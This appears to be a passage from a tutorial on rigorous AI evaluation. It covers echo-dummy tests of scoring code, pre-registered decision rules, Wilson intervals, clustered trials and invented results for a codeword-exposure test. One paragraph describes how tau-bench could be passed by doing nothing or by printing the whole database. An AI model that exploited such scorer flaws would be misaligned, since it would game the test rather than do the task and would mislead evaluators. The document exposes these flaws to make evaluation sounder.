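Before paying for any model runs, the evaluator can test the scoring program on a dummy that returns its prompt as the answer. Promptfoo's *Echo Provider* returns the finished prompt this way, without calling an outside service. An example in its documentation asks for a summary of a sentence about a quick brown fox, then checks that the output contains "quick brown fox". The echo passes this check without summarising anything.

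In the codeword test, the echo should produce both flower names in every condition, because the question contains both. A program that searched only for "marigold" would give it a hit rate of 100%. The evaluator then removes the flower names from the question and runs the echo again. The results should match the first column of the table, including the clean result with an empty context. If "marigold" is missing from the echo's output in the realistic condition, the template has dropped the sentence. The echo can't detect cuts that the real model's provider makes later.

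A similar tool, PyPI's *llm-echo*, works with the command-line program LLM. It returns the prompt along with the system prompt and earlier messages, or any fixed text the evaluator chooses. The evaluator can use fixed replies of "none" and "marigold" to imitate the silent detector and the habitual guesser. A third reply could be "The minutes mention marigold, but it isn't the codeword", which a simple word search would wrongly count as a report. Willison (2026) describes a new option that adds a fake block of reasoning, which the evaluator can use to check whether the scoring program mistakenly searches the reasoning as well as the answer.

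Dummies have exposed serious faults in published tests. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined τ-bench, which tests AI agents on customer-service tasks. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it leaves the records unchanged. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. In another 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, the scorer searched the reply for text from the database, so an agent could pass by printing the whole database.

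A dummy that gives the right answers is a positive control for the scoring. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) replayed recorded runs through τ-bench's scorer without calling a model. A successful run scored 1 and the same run with one corrupted database entry scored 0, so the scorer distinguished the two. An empty run still passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks.

If another model does the scoring, the evaluator has to test that model too. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026), a study of database migration, found that an AI judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at a temperature of 0.

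### The decision rule

The evaluator writes down the rule before running the case. Grynets and colleagues also compute a hash of each plan, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. Publishing the hash in advance lets others check later that the plan hasn't changed.

The rule for the codeword test uses 95% intervals throughout:

- **Basic requirements.** The detector must report "marigold" in at least 57 of the 60 runs with the obvious target. Its selectivity, the report rate for the target minus that for the distractor, must have an interval entirely above zero.
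- **Exposure found.** The lower limit of the report rate in the case must be above the upper limit of every false-report rate. These are the rates for "marigold" in the empty context, "marigold" when lavender is the codeword, and "lavender" when it is only the boat's name.
- **Null that can be trusted.** The lower limit of the hit rate must be at least 50 percentage points above the highest of those upper limits. The result must also rule out that 10% or more of the minutes gave the codeword.
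- **No verdict.** This covers every other result.

The third false-report rate covers the possibility that the minutes in the case might mention marigolds in passing. The boat's name tests how often the detector mistakes such a mention for the codeword, although the detector might make this mistake more often when there is no real codeword to report.

The rule requires a gap of 50 points between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate because the correction for misses and false alarms becomes unstable when the two are close, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns. The figures of 57 runs, 50 points and 10% are judgement calls, and a more serious allegation might justify stricter ones.

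### Sixty trials per condition

The table gives the invented results of the controls.

| Condition | Word reported | Runs | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious target | marigold | 60 of 60 | 100% | 94–100% |
| Empty context | marigold | 0 of 60 | 0% | 0–6% |
| Distractor alone | marigold | 0 of 60 | 0% | 0–6% |
| Target with distractor | marigold | 51 of 60 | 85% | 74–92% |
| Target with distractor | lavender | 3 of 60 | 5% | 2–14% |
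| Realistic target | marigold | 54 of 60 | 90% | 80–95% |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the usual formula for a 95% interval, p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate observed in n trials. For 0 false alarms in 60 trials, this gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the evaluator knew that the detector never raised false alarms. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the formula on simulated results with a known true rate. Even with 100 trials, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

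For small samples, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which the table uses:

[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For the realistic target, p is 0.9 and n is 60, so the interval runs from 0.80 to 0.95. Both methods agree closely with the usual formula when there are thousands of trials, so the evaluator loses nothing by using them throughout.

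A quick rule also gives an upper bound on the false-alarm rate when no false alarms occur. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when f is about 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on f. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. With 60 trials, the bound is 3/60, or 5%. The Wilson limit is slightly higher, at 6%, because it leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one end. Lowering the 3/n bound to 1% would take 300 trials without a false alarm.

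The selectivity is 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80. To find its uncertainty, the evaluator scores each run +1 if the detector names only marigold, −1 if it names only lavender, and 0 otherwise. That gives 51 scores of +1, three of −1 and six of 0. The standard error is the standard deviation of these scores divided by √60, or 0.066, so the interval runs from 0.67 to 0.93.

Treating the two rates as separate experiments would give 0.69 to 0.91, which is too narrow. Miller notes that pairing usually narrows an interval, because two models tend to do badly on the same questions. Here it widens the interval, because a one-word reply that names marigold can't also name lavender. A Bayesian interval, which Bowyer and colleagues prefer for differences in small samples, would run from about 0.61 to 0.88, which still shows that the detector isn't just repeating the minutes.

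### Trials that share a prompt or a word

These intervals assume that each trial provides separate information. Suppose the evaluator had only 12 sets of minutes and ran each one five times. If the detector misses the codeword in one set because the clause is hard to find, it will probably miss it in most of the other runs on that set. The effective number of trials is roughly

60 / (1 + (5 − 1)·ρ)

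where ρ is the correlation between runs on the same minutes. If ρ is 0.5, the 60 trials are worth about 20. After 20 independent trials with no false alarms, the 95% bound is 14% instead of 5%. When there are no false alarms at all, the results can't show how large ρ is, so it is much safer to use 60 different prompts.

Miller measured this effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Miller's correction needs a fairly large number of groups (here, passages). In simulations with small samples, Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave reliable intervals.

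Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem. It makes repeated answers to one prompt more alike, but Miller shows that it can increase the differences between prompts. In one of Miller's examples, a true-or-false test, reducing the temperature to zero tripled the smallest variance that repeated sampling could achieve. Lowering the temperature would also mean testing the assistant at a setting the operator may not use.

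All 60 trials with the realistic target used the same word, "marigold". That suits an allegation about "marigold", but it gives little evidence of how well the detector would find "copper", since the judges that read stories for hidden words did far better with some words than with others. To estimate a hit rate for codewords in general, the evaluator would need many different words. Sixty trials split evenly among six words could give little more information about that rate than six trials would.

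### Testing many targets

An evaluator with no particular word in mind may search the 60 replies for 100 possible codewords. If each search has a 5% chance of a false finding, the evaluator should expect about five false findings even if the minutes gave no codeword.

Suppose the evaluator compares the case with the empty-context control for each word, using Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small yes-or-no samples. With one target and no false alarms in the 60 control runs, six reports in the 60 case runs would be significant at the 5% level. With 100 targets, a simple correction divides the 5% threshold by 100, so the evaluator needs 12 reports.

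The Python library presented in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) uses Holm's method, a slightly more powerful version of the correction. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/100, the next with 0.05/99, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The correction has to cover every comparison the evaluator made, including those left out of the report. As a demonstration, Chandrahas compared the published scores of every pair of nine language models, making 36 comparisons. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.

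### Three verdicts

The evaluator now runs the case. The table gives four possible sets of results, all invented. In each set, the detector found the obvious target in all 60 runs and never reported "marigold" when lavender was the codeword.

| Runs out of 60 | Exposure found | Null that can be trusted | No verdict: too many misses | No verdict: too many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty context: marigold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
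| Target with distractor: marigold | 51 | 51 | 8 | 51 |
| Target with distractor: lavender | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Realistic target: marigold | 54 | 54 | 9 | 54 |
| Case: marigold | 21 | 0 | 0 | 21 |

The detector reported "marigold" in 21 of 60 case runs, or 35%, with an interval from 24% to 48%. The lower limit is well above 14%, the highest upper limit for any kind of false report. Fourteen reports would have been enough to put the lower limit above 14%. The evaluator can conclude that "marigold" was given as the codeword in some runs, though it might have appeared in another part of the context, such as the system prompt.

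Correcting for missed codewords gives an estimate of 0.35/0.90, or 39% of the runs. It depends on the measured hit and false-alarm rates, which are uncertain too. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) handles this by drawing 200,000 sets of plausible values for all three rates and applying the correction to each. The method allows for a true hit rate below 100% even when the detector has no misses in its control runs. In the codeword test, including all three sources of uncertainty gives an interval of roughly 25% to 53%.

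**Here the null result can be trusted.** The detector didn't report "marigold" in any of the 60 case runs, so the upper limit of the report rate is 6%. Its hit rate could be as low as 80%. Dividing 6% by 80% gives 7.5%, so at most 7.5% of such minutes could have given the codeword. This is below the 10% limit, but it holds only if the minutes would have stated the codeword in much the same way as the control did.

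The evaluator can draw a stronger conclusion about these 60 sets of minutes alone. With a hit rate of 80%, the detector would miss a single codeword 20% of the time. If misses are independent, it would miss both of two codewords in different sets only 4% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence that no more than one set gave the codeword.

With these controls, 1 to 13 reports would have been inconclusive, because that is too many to rule out exposure in 10% of the minutes but too few to rule out that the detector was picking up passing mentions.

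The third column of results doesn't allow a verdict. The case again produced no reports, but the detector found only 9 of 60 realistic targets. Its hit rate could be as low as 8%, so as many as 74% of the minutes could have given the codeword. The 60 hits with the obvious target don't help, because that target had the codeword on the last line, and nobody alleges that it was there in the case. If the case had produced reports, they could still have supported a finding of exposure, because the detector gave no false reports.

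*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similar problem with an AI judge that checked conversations with transaction agents. The judge caught about a fifth of the known kinds of defect, and in one set of results it reported none. The paper concludes that this result can't set an upper limit on the true defect rate without independent checks by humans. Even a limit as weak as 74% couldn't be calculated, because the hit rate counted kinds of defect, while the judge's reports counted individual conversation turns.

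In the last column, the case produced 21 reports, as many as when the evaluator found exposure. But the detector also reported "marigold" in 18 of 60 runs with no minutes, so its false-alarm rate could be as high as 43%, above the lower limit of 24% for the case. The evaluator can take the flower names out of the question and repeat all the controls. If the false alarms continue, the evaluator can't settle the allegation with this detector.
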